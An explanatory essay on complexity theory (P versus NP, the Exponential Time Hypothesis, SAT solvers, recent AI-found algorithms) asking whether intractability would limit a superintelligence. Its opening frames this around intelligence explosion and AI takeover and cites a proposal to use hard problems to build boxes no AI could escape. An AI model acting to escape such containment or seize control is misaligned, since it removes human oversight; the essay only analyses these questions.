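# Would a superintelligence need super-polynomial algorithms? Computational complexity and the limits of what AI could accomplish

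## What the question asks, and the complexity theory it needs

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Sorting twice as many names takes a little more than twice as long. But with every known method guaranteed to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, the work eventually outgrows any fixed power of the number of cities. Computer scientists call this super-polynomial growth, and it means that a somewhat longer list can put the answer beyond every computer on Earth.

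A superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, would still be a program running on machines. If its tasks included problems that take super-polynomial time, being much smarter or faster might help it surprisingly little. An intelligence explosion (rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI systems) might then stall, and a takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against human wishes, might fail. If the system could do without solving such problems, or had fast algorithms for them, this limit would not apply.

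In a blog post, Bowyer (2017) considered two extreme cases of how intelligence might scale with computer size. If a computer ten times bigger is ten times smarter, machines that design machines could quickly surpass humans. If being ten times smarter instead takes a computer e^10 (about 22,000) times bigger, both machines and humans would struggle to find the resources to build smarter machines. A more recent essay from the venture firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, proposes using hard problems to build boxes that no AI could escape, because the intractability results hold however smart the AI is.

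Getting from a theorem about running time to a conclusion about power takes several steps, which Gwern Branwen lays out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* in order to attack them. The steps are that (1) most tasks an intelligent agent must solve belong to hard classes, (2) any agent can solve hard tasks only at small sizes, (3) the best agent can therefore solve sizes only slightly larger than its rivals can, (4) it therefore collects only slightly greater rewards, and (5) the long-run consequences are therefore small. Mathematics bears on the first three steps, but the last two are claims about the world that don't follow from any theorem about algorithms.

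### Three things "need" can mean

People who ask whether a superintelligence would need super-polynomial algorithms often have different questions in mind.

Some people take the question to be whether thinking itself requires super-polynomial time. Mikko Särelä (2005) quotes a version of this from Phil Goetz, a fellow mailing list member, in a reply to a message titled *Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI* (unfriendly AI). Goetz held that smarter thinking comes from adding layers of abstraction or more knowledge, and that the computation needed for reasoning then rises exponentially with the number of things reasoned about. If so, an AI with a tenth or a hundredth of a human's computing power could never outthink a human, or could do so only very slowly.

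Others take the question to be about the difficulty of building the mind. A program might take little computation to run and still be nearly impossible to find. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* hypothesizes that programs for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are complex in a technical sense that combines a program's length with its running time, and that producing one is therefore computationally intractable. Bowyer makes the same distinction for today's neural networks, between the time it takes to train a network and the time the trained network takes to answer. Similarly, a person takes years to learn to read but can then read a page in a minute or two.

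Särelä's own worry was about the problems an AI would take on. However little computation its thinking requires, an AI still has to solve a scheduling problem to find an optimal schedule, or a planning problem to find an unbreakable plan, and he observed that many of the interesting problems are NP-hard (defined below). He expected the first of them to be the AI's improvement of itself. That case is hard to classify, because an AI that designs its successor is both solving a problem and building a mind.

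Each of these can be easy or hard regardless of the others. The size n that the running time depends on also differs between them. For running, n might be the number of facts under consideration; for building, the length of the program sought or the amount of training data; for a task, the number of deliveries or the number of variables in a formula. In Bowyer's two cases, n is smartness, for which complexity theory has no unit. Showing exponential growth in one of these therefore doesn't by itself show anything about the others.

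### Running time

An algorithm is a procedure that a machine can follow step by step. Its running time is the number of steps it takes, as a function of n, the length of the input. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), the official statement of the question for the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize, defines T(n) as the number of steps an algorithm takes on its slowest input of length n. Under its definition, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed k, T(n) is at most n^k + k for every n. Running times such as n^2 and n^3 qualify, and so does n^100.

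A running time is super-polynomial if it eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Exponential time, such as 2^n, is the familiar example, but some super-polynomial running times, such as 2^√n, grow far more slowly.

Here n is the length of the input, not the number written in it. The schoolbook way to look for a factor of a 60-digit number is to try every candidate up to its square root. The input is only 60 digits long, but there are about 10^30 candidates. Every two extra digits multiply the work by ten, so the method takes exponential time, even though it looks like one simple loop.

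*P ?= NP* (Aaronson 2017), a survey, gives the theoretical reason for drawing the line at polynomials. They are the smallest class of functions that contains the linear ones and stays closed when one adds, multiplies or nests them. If an n^2 procedure feeds an output of length n^2 into an n^3 procedure, the second stage takes n^6 steps, which is still polynomial. Cook notes that the Turing machine, the simple abstract computer on which the definitions rest, can generally simulate more efficient designs by at most squaring or cubing the time. So a redesigned chip, however clever its designer, doesn't move a problem across the line. Aaronson says most computer scientists and physicists expect one exception, the quantum computer.

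### P, NP and a formula solved by hand

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some algorithm can check a yes answer in polynomial time, given the right evidence.

The standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables (some of them perhaps negated) with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Here is Cook's own small example with the letters changed:

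(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (A or not B or D) and (not A or not C or not D)

Four variables allow sixteen assignments, but we don't need to try them all. Setting A to true satisfies the first and third clauses, whatever the other variables are. The second clause still needs B true or C false, and the fourth needs C false or D false. Setting C to false satisfies both, so B and D can be anything. The answer is therefore yes, and "A true, C false" is short evidence that anyone can check against the four clauses.

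A no-answer is harder to confirm. Aaronson gives a formula on three variables (his version of 3-SAT also allows shorter clauses) whose clauses set four requirements: at least one variable is true, at least one is false, the first equals the second, and the second equals the third. The last two make all three variables equal, which contradicts the first two, so no assignment works. Seeing this takes a small insight, and a formula with hundreds of variables may not offer one. We can always try every assignment, but that means checking up to 2^n of them for n variables. Better methods exist, but no known method runs in polynomial time on every formula.

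"NP" stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time". A nondeterministic machine is an imaginary one that may branch into several next moves at each step, and it answers yes if any branch ends in yes. This is equivalent to guessing the evidence and then checking it. Many people misread "NP" as "non-polynomial". For example, *Hardness of NP* (2012), a blog post, corrects an American Physical Society article that took "NP-hard" to mean not solvable in polynomial time.

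Reading NP as "non-polynomial" leads to mistakes in arguments about AI. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. A task can therefore be in NP and still be easy, such as deciding whether a number is a perfect square. Reading NP this way also assumes an answer to whether P equals NP, which is still an open question.

The arguments require NP-hardness, which is defined using reductions. A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another, so that a solver for the second also solves the first. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Such a group is called a clique. 3-SAT translates into the problem of finding cliques, even though cliques seem to have nothing to do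 with logic.

We can turn the four-clause formula above into a group of twelve people, one for each entry in each clause. Two people are friends if they come from different clauses and their entries don't contradict each other, so an "A" from one clause and a "not A" from another are never friends. Any four mutual friends must come from four different clauses, and since none of their entries contradict, all four can be true together. A clique of four therefore gives a satisfying assignment. In the example, "A" from the first clause, "not C" from the second, "A" from the third and "not C" from the fourth are all friends, and they give the solution found by hand.

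The translation is quick, since a formula with m clauses gives 3m people and at most about 9m^2/2 pairs to consider. A fast general method for finding cliques would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT. To show that finding cliques is hard, one translates a problem already believed hard into a clique problem. Translating the clique problem into a hard problem would not show this, because easy problems can also be translated into hard ones.

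A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would prove that P equals NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete. Some NP-hard problems lie outside NP and may be harder.

It isn't obvious that NP-hard problems exist, but Cook showed in 1971 that 3-SAT is one, and Leonid Levin independently found a similar result. For any problem in NP, a program can check proposed evidence, and a logical formula can describe that program's run step by step, with variables standing for the unknown evidence. The formula can be satisfied exactly when some evidence would pass the check. A year later Richard Karp added 20 more natural problems by reduction, and the list now runs to many thousands, including a good share of the routing and scheduling problems in industry.

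### What a faster machine buys

Suppose a machine does 10^18 steps a second. Some existing supercomputers are this fast, if each arithmetic operation counts as a step. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists Germany's JUPITER Booster, ranked fifth in June 2026, at 1.000 exaflop/s, which is 10^18 operations a second, and China's LineShine, ranked first, at 2.198 exaflop/s. The table shows how long a machine doing 10^18 steps a second would take for five rates of growth.

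| Steps needed | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^3 | under a microsecond | under a microsecond | under a microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| n^10 | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds | 32,000 years | 3 × 10^14 years |
| 1.01^n | under a microsecond | under a microsecond | under a microsecond | 5 × 10^17 years |
| 2^√n | under a microsecond | under a microsecond | under a microsecond | 40,000 years |
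| 2^n | 1 millisecond | 40,000 years | 3 × 10^275 years | about 10^2985 years |

The bottom row shows why people think complexity might limit a superintelligence. At n = 100, a cubic algorithm takes a million steps and finishes in a trillionth of a second. An algorithm that takes 2^n steps finishes in about a millisecond at n = 50, but at n = 100 it needs about 1.3 × 10^30 steps, which would take 40,000 years.

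A faster computer hardly helps with an algorithm that takes 2^n steps. In a year the machine can run about 3 × 10^25 steps, enough for n = 84. A machine a thousand times faster would reach n = 94, because a thousand is roughly 2^10 and each increase of 1 in n doubles the number of steps. A machine a million times faster would reach 104. With the same thousandfold speed-up, the cubic algorithm could handle inputs ten times as long, 3 billion instead of 300 million. If a superintelligence's advantage over humans were mainly speed, and its work were mainly of the 2^n kind, it could increase n by only a few dozen.

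### Why polynomial does not mean feasible

The middle rows of the table show that a polynomial algorithm can be impractical and an exponential one fast. An n^10 algorithm is polynomial, but at n = 1,000 it takes 32,000 years. The function 1.01^n is exponential, but at n = 1,000 it comes to only about 21,000 steps, which a phone would finish in well under a second. The exponential does eventually overtake the polynomials, passing n^3 at around n = 2,340 and n^10 at around n = 9,170, and by n = 10,000 it is hopelessly slow. But the crossover can come after the largest input anybody has, so a result about growth as n increases without bound (an asymptotic result) may not apply to sizes that occur in practice.

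Complexity theorists know this. Cook remarks that no computer could ever carry out n^100 steps, even for an input of size 10. Aaronson compares running times of 1.0000001^n and n^1000, where the exponential is clearly preferable for any practical n. They defend drawing the line at polynomial time on empirical grounds. Aaronson says that most of the problems people care about in P turn out to have linear, quadratic or cubic algorithms, while most of those outside P have required c^n steps by any known method, for some c well above 1. When the first polynomial algorithm for a problem is slow, later work has often lowered the exponent.

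That is a decent record, but it covers only the problems people have happened to study, and the next one may not fit the pattern. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could work fine on the problems people actually have. Whether an algorithm is polynomial is therefore only a first clue to what a superintelligence could do, and we also need to know the exponent and the input size n.

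### What the theorems leave out

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that NP-hardness results mainly concern deterministic, fully general solutions. If P ≠ NP, no deterministic algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time, even if a superintelligence runs it. A practical task may not require a method that is deterministic, exact, or polynomial-time on every instance.

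Constant factors don't affect the classification. Cook's example is a family of graph algorithms that take time proportional to n^3, but with a constant so large that nobody can run them. Leaving out constants matters even more when comparing two solvers. Suppose a person tests one assignment of a formula each second and the machine in the table tests 10^18. A formula with n variables has 2^n assignments. In an hour, the person can test every assignment of a formula with 11 variables, and the machine can do the same with 71. Both searches take exponential time, but with 40 variables the person would need about 35,000 years and the machine about a microsecond.

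T(n) also leaves out easy inputs, because it measures only the slowest input of each length. If every clause of a 3-SAT formula contains at least one variable without a "not", then setting every variable to true satisfies the formula, whether it has four variables or a million. How often real inputs are easy depends on where they come from, and cipher designers, for example, deliberately produce hard ones.

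The theorems in their basic form are also about exact answers. A delivery route one percent longer than the shortest counts as wrong, though the difference may be too small for the driver to notice. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make the problem easier, since for many NP-hard problems even getting within a reasonable factor of the best answer is NP-hard.

Running time also doesn't measure how useful an answer is to whoever gets it. A thousandfold faster machine adds only ten units to the n it can handle, but that gain can still matter. Suppose a rival's secret message is protected by a 90-bit key, and the only attack is to try all 2^90 keys, one per step. The machine in the table needs up to 39 years, while the faster one needs at most about two weeks, so its owner can read the message while it is still useful.

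## What has been proved about hard problems by December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, nobody has proved or disproved that P equals NP. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026, Axios) reports that most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP. But in October and November, AI systems answered several related questions, and one answer disproved a conjecture that hundreds of papers had relied on.

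In late November, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% in October, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). That change increased his probability that P = NP by two-thirds, from 3% to 5%. He then raised his confidence in P ≠ NP by a point after proofs of an algebraic relative of the conjecture.

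His numbers concern only whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. P ≠ NP would still allow running times such as 2^√n, so the argument that a much faster machine could handle only slightly larger problems needs a stronger premise. People who made that argument usually assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) states it as the hypothesis that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in about 2^(εn) steps.

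Researchers had spent decades lowering the number that multiplies n in the exponent of 2. Exhaustive search, which tries every assignment, has a multiplier of 1. John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.618^n steps, which is a multiplier of 0.69. (He is a consultant, not the Cook who proved 3-SAT NP-complete.) The best deterministic algorithm before October had a multiplier of 0.41. ETH was the conjecture that no algorithm can lower the multiplier below some fixed number greater than zero.

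A floor like that would have constrained a superintelligence. A thousandfold speed-up lets exhaustive search handle about 10 more variables, and lets an algorithm with a multiplier of 0.41 handle about 24 more. If the multiplier could never fall below some number c, the same speed-up would never add more than about 10/c variables on the hardest formulas, no matter who designed the algorithm.

OpenAI announced a refutation of ETH on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent eventually drops below every fixed fraction of n as n grows. Anthropic also had the result checked by computer in the proof language Lean. Both companies' algorithms do more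 than was needed to refute ETH, because they count the satisfying assignments instead of only deciding whether one exists.

Majdoddin (2026) explains Anthropic's method in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The method divides the clauses into groups. For each group, it lists every way to set the group's variables and marks the settings that satisfy the group's clauses. Picking one marked setting from each group gives a satisfying assignment if the settings agree wherever two groups share a variable. Counting satisfying assignments therefore means counting the combinations that agree.

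The agreement checks make this slow. Each check involves one bit shared by two groups, so trying all values of S shared bits takes 2^S steps. Anthropic's algorithm arranges the groups in a square grid and rewrites the checks as a sum of simpler terms, some with plus signs and some with minus signs. In each term, it takes little computation to merge either all the groups in each row or all the groups in each column. The merged groups form a smaller problem of the same kind, and the algorithm applies the method again.

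Each extra level of this procedure squares the number of groups, K, that the algorithm can handle, and multiplies the exponent by about 0.71, or 1/√2. Two levels therefore halve the exponent but raise K to the fourth power. Put another way, the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K. Since K can be no larger than a small root of n, this produces the √log n in Anthropic's final bound:

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

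The log log n comes from an earlier step that breaks a formula with very many clauses into formulas with fewer.

### How large a formula must be before the new algorithms help

If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, the multiplier of n is log log n / √log n. At n = 2^16, or 65,536 variables, log n is 16 and log log n is 4, so the multiplier is 4/4 = 1, the same as exhaustive search. At n = 2^256 it is 8/16 = 0.5, and at n = 2^1024 it is 10/32, or about 0.31.

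The older algorithm with a multiplier of 0.41 is therefore still better at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77. For comparison, the observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10^80 atoms. Under these generous assumptions, Anthropic's bound overtakes the older one at about 2^470 variables.

The real constants make this much worse. Majdoddin reproduces a remark from Anthropic's paper that the paper's bound beats exhaustive search only when the logarithm of the number of clauses exceeds 8,000. That threshold is for formulas with as many clauses as variables, which are easier for the method than general ones.

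A different problem with OpenAI's algorithm is that it uses its new method only on enormous inputs. It runs tests to decide when to use the method, and in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated when those tests first succeed from the parameters in OpenAI's paper. The version with the best bound does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

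| Algorithm and type of formula | Compared with | Size needed | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version with the best bound | exhaustive search | at least 2^131071 variables and clauses | Szeider |
| Anthropic, equal numbers of clauses and variables | exhaustive search | more than 2^8000 clauses | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, equal numbers of clauses and variables | best earlier algorithms | about 2^33858 clauses | Majdoddin |
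| The same, with Majdoddin's improvements | best earlier algorithms | about 2^420 clauses | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic, any 3-SAT formula | best earlier algorithms | about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables | Majdoddin |
| The same, with Majdoddin's improvements | best earlier algorithms | about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables | Majdoddin |

No computer could store any of these formulas, so the two algorithms as published provide no speed-up on inputs a superintelligence could be given. Neither company presented its algorithm as something to run.

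A superintelligence might improve these algorithms quickly. Majdoddin wrote his paper with Claude models, and it is dated three days after Anthropic's. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, he cut the required size from 2^33858 to about 2^420. But he also proved that, in a model that counts only the main part of the computation, no algorithm in the same grid family as Anthropic's can beat earlier methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Better constants don't remove this limit. A usable version would need the exponent to shrink much faster as K grows, and Majdoddin argues that this takes a kind of building block that no known construction provides.

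That is decent evidence that tinkering won't lead to a practical algorithm, but it isn't evidence against a quite different algorithm. ETH is no longer a reason to think no such algorithm exists.

### What replaces ETH

Computer scientists had derived hundreds of results from ETH, each showing that some problem can't be solved within a certain time unless ETH is false. Since ETH is false, none of those arguments, as written, proves its time bound. *WIRED*, in a headline that Brunner and colleagues quote, called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

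Brunner and colleagues show that most of the damage is slight. They go back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out algorithms that solve satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for formulas with clauses of any length, where L is the length of the formula and ε is any fixed number above zero. They prove that this is equivalent to ruling out time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for 3-SAT with n variables.

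The October algorithms don't come close to violating this. An exponent of n^0.9 would mean multiplying n by n^(−0.1), which is about 2^(−102) at n = 2^1024. Anthropic's multiplier at that n is about 0.31, even without its constant.

The older ETH results mostly still hold, with slightly different exponents. One example is finding a round trip through every point of a network drawn without crossing lines. ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

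The new algorithms are also known to speed up only some other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists some that inherit a faster algorithm, including independent set, which asks for a large group of points in a network with no two joined. It also lists problems for which no such transfer is known, most of which require the chosen points to be connected. The natural formula for connectedness uses about n log n variables instead of n. With that many variables, the exponent in Anthropic's bound is roughly n √log n log log n, which grows faster than n, so the improvement disappears.

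The theoretical case that hard problems would limit a superintelligence is therefore weaker than it was in September, but the practical case hasn't changed. Even an algorithm that refuted the Satisfiability Hypothesis might be too slow to help. At n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.9) steps would need about 2^500, which is far too many to run. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps would need about 2^32, which is feasible.

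### The permanent and the determinant

The November result that again raised Aaronson's confidence concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both use every possible product of one entry from each row, with no two entries in the same column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest. A grid with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 products.

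The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut. Adding one row to another leaves the determinant the same, so we can use such operations to clear the entries below the diagonal and then multiply along it, which takes about n^3 steps. The shortcut fails for the permanent. The grid with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has determinant 1 and permanent 1. Add the first row to the second and the rows become (1, 1) and (1, 2). The determinant is still 1, but the permanent is now 3. The best known methods for computing permanents take roughly 2^n steps.

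Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no circuit built from additions, multiplications and constants can compute the permanent with a polynomial number of operations. This conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP, where VP is roughly the class of algebraic expressions that small circuits of this kind can compute, and VNP is an algebraic counterpart of NP that contains the permanent.

Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs less than four hours apart on 23 November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) reports in *After the Riemann Hypothesis, the Algebraic Version of P≠NP Is Proved* that Anthropic's 70-page paper lists Claude as its only author and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean code. For more than forty years, nobody had proved that the permanent needs more than about n^2 log n operations.

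Aaronson gives Anthropic's new lower bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) and OpenAI's as exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). If we ignore the constant and use base-2 logarithms, Anthropic's bound is n^((log n)^(1/3)), which equals n^2 at n = 256, n^3 at n = 2^27 and n^4 at n = 2^64. The exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, as Valiant's conjecture requires, but it grows extremely slowly. At n = 256 the bound is 65,536 operations, while the best known method takes about 2^256.

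This doesn't settle P versus NP, as Anthropic's abstract plainly states. One reason is that an ordinary program can inspect the digits of a number and choose its next step accordingly, whereas Valiant's circuits can only add and multiply. The other is that the permanent is about counting. If the grid has a 1 wherever a worker is qualified for a job and a 0 elsewhere, its permanent is the number of ways to fill every job. Deciding whether there is at least one way is in P, so a proof that counting is hard doesn't show that deciding is hard.

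Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, that if VP equalled VNP, small circuits could solve every problem in NP. The November proofs rule out this one way that NP problems could have been easy, which is a sensible reason for someone like Aaronson to raise his confidence that they are hard by a point.

A superintelligence can't have a polynomial-size circuit of this kind for exact permanents, but it is hard to think of a plan that would suffer as a result. Where permanents are useful, an approximate value may be enough. In the early 2000s, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a polynomial-time method that uses random sampling to estimate the permanent of any grid without negative numbers as closely as one likes.

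### Faster algorithms for problems already in P

Some of the autumn's other results concern problems that computers already solve in polynomial time. These results might seem more useful to an AI, because a lower exponent can greatly reduce running time at realistic input sizes.

The most prominent example is matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing time in neural networks. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^3 operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of 2.81, and many theorists came to believe that the best possible exponent was 2. OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4 on 6 October, and on 24 November it proved that no method has a lower exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) found the second result more shocking, because he had never expected a lower bound above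 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

For n = 16,384, or 2^14, the schoolbook method needs about 2^42 multiplications, and n^(9/4) is 2^31.5, about 1,400 times fewer. But the exponent leaves out the constant factor. If the new method's constant were 1,400 times larger than the schoolbook one, the gain at this size would vanish. If it were a million times larger, the two methods would need equally many multiplications at 100 million rows, on a grid with 10^16 entries. The record-holding methods since the 1980s have had constants too large to be useful on any grid that people multiply, so software still relies on the schoolbook method and occasionally on Strassen's. The 9/4 exponent doesn't show whether OpenAI's method has the same problem, and the result by itself doesn't speed up any AI system.

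The lower bound means that no AI, however capable, will find a general method with exponent 2. At n = 16,384, the difference between exponents 2 and 9/4 is a factor of about 11. An engineer would like to have that speedup, but its absence wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion. The bound also applies to multiplying arbitrary grids exactly, whereas neural networks tolerate rounding and often use grids with exploitable patterns.

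The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is an even better example of a famous bound being beaten without practical effect. The standard method, which dates from the 1960s, takes about N log N steps for a signal of N numbers. On 6 October OpenAI replaced log N with log N raised to a power of 0.999..., with about a dozen nines. For a signal of 2^60 numbers, that saves a few parts in a trillion, before counting any overhead. In November OpenAI lowered the power to 1/2 and proved that it can go no lower. For 2^20 numbers, this could cut the number of steps by a factor of about 4.5 if the constants are equal, which is useful but modest.

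Linear programming is the problem of choosing quantities, such as how much of each product a factory should make, to maximise profit within limits that are all weighted sums. Polynomial-time methods have existed since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps they take grows with the number of digits in the data. Sophie Huiberts (2026) explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that on 24 November OpenAI released the first strongly polynomial algorithm, which theorists had wanted for decades. The number of steps it takes depends only on how many quantities and limits there are.

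This will make little difference to most users, because practical data has a limited number of digits and existing software already solves linear programs with millions of quantities. Much of that software uses the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the space of allowed plans. OpenAI also disproved the conjecture that a path of polynomial length always connects any two corners. So no rule for choosing the next corner can make the simplex method polynomial on every input if it starts from a badly placed corner. Companies will keep using the method because such inputs rarely come up. The disproof therefore has little practical effect, like the refutation of ETH, which showed that a problem is easier than people thought.

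But the history of linear programming is also a reason not to overstate this point. The first polynomial algorithm, Leonid Khachiyan's in 1979, was too slow to compete with the simplex method. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar found another, and methods descended from it are now in everyday use. An impractical theorem can give people a reason to look for a better algorithm. If AI does the looking, the delay might be shorter than five years. For ETH, however, Majdoddin's limit on grid algorithms suggests that the successor would have to start from a different idea.

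### Is a proof of P ≠ NP close?

After the matrix multiplication result, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". On 3 December, when all of these results were public, Lance Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that he too believes P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

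Fortnow had given his reasons in June, in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). A fast algorithm for finding cliques need not search for cliques at all. It might instead compute a list of numbers called eigenvalues from the network and look at the gaps between those in prime-numbered positions. That idea doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every fast procedure, including this one.

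One commenter objected that Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, also rules out infinitely many algorithms, and does so simply. Another replied that ruling out every algorithm for a problem is much easier than ruling out the fast ones. Turing's argument uses diagonalization, which constructs a problem that every program gets wrong on at least one input. Theorists have known since the 1970s that this technique can't settle P versus NP on its own. An argument that uses only diagonalization and simulation would still hold if every machine could get answers from the same outside source in a single step, but P equals NP with some such sources and not with others.

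The two November proofs of VP ≠ VNP may matter here. Aaronson reports that both seem to compress a circuit in some complicated way and then finish with diagonalization. He thinks this should get around another obstacle, the natural proofs barrier, which blocks many attempts that rely on a simple property common to hard functions. He doesn't yet know how the proofs get around an algebraic version of the obstacle to diagonalization. If someone works this out and the technique carries over to ordinary programs, Fortnow's complaint that nobody has a viable approach would no longer apply.

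Some of the evidence Fortnow gave in June is already out of date. He wrote then that he couldn't get an AI to produce a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. Less than six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI had Lean proofs of VP ≠ VNP. But he had also suggested trying something easier first, such as showing that no algorithm solves satisfiability in quadratic time. Neither VP ≠ VNP nor the matrix multiplication bound is that kind of result, because both are about arithmetic circuits. Ruling out a proof for a whole lifetime seems too confident after this autumn, but nobody has published a way to get from results about these circuits to results about ordinary programs.

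The date of a proof that P ≠ NP matters less to the power of a superintelligence than one might expect. Fortnow and Aaronson both think P ≠ NP, and people who design algorithms already assume it. A proof also wouldn't rule out an algorithm that takes only 1.01^n steps. Before October, people who accepted ETH could still hope that no such algorithm exists for 3-SAT. We now know that one exists for large enough formulas, but Anthropic's bound guarantees this only from about 2^2,100,000 variables, even if its constant is ignored.

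## Why problems that are hard in the worst case are often solved in practice

An NP-hardness proof concerns the worst-case inputs, which a company planning its deliveries may never encounter. People who have to solve NP-hard problems exploit the structure of their inputs, accept nearly optimal answers, use randomized algorithms, or change the problem to make it easier.

### Structured inputs

A SAT solver looks for values of the variables that make a logical formula true. Chip designers use SAT solvers to find errors. They write a formula that can be made true exactly when some series of inputs makes the chip misbehave within a set number of steps. If the solver shows that no values make the formula true, the design has no such error. Solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, sometimes in seconds.

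The older solvers set one variable at a time and follow the consequences. If every entry but one in a clause is false, the last one must be true, and setting it may force others. When a clause comes out false, the solver undoes its last guess and tries the opposite value. In the second half of the 1990s, researchers added clause learning, in which the solver traces each contradiction to the guesses that caused it and adds a clause forbidding that combination. If setting A true and F false leads to a contradiction, the new clause is "not A or F", which rules out a quarter of all assignments for the rest of the search.

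*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) reports that solvers using clause learning and better rules for choosing variables solved chip-verification formulas up to a hundred times faster than any other approach. The usual explanation is that industrial formulas have a hidden structure. Most gates on a chip connect to only a few others, so a contradiction tends to have a local cause. But nobody can define this structure well enough to predict how long a solver will take. Researchers have found features that correlate with fast solving, yet a formula with those features can still be slow to solve, and solvers still cannot handle some formulas with only a few hundred variables.

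Computers have also become faster. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) separated the effect of faster computers from that of better solvers by running old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

| Solver | Formulas solved on the 1999 computer | Formulas solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
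| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The best new solver on the old computer solved 106 formulas, while the best old solver on the new computer solved 93. Improving both hardware and software gains more than the sum of the separate improvements. Grasp solved 73 formulas on the old machine. New hardware alone adds 20, new software alone adds 33, and both together add 122. The exact split depends on the test set, and Fichte and colleagues deliberately chose formulas that weren't hopeless for the old solvers or the old machine.

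AI systems can already help improve solver software. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite SAT solvers and keep the changes that help. It started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition and got feedback only from that year's formulas. Its solvers outperformed the winners of the 2025 competition.

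### Nearly the best tour

The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, has a similar record. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions an exact solution for 85,900 "cities", which were points that a laser had to visit on a computer chip. The number of possible tours of those points has more than 386,000 digits. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, nobody has proved which route is shortest, but a known route of about 7.5 million kilometres is within 0.0474% of it, so a perfect route would save at most about 3,600 kilometres.

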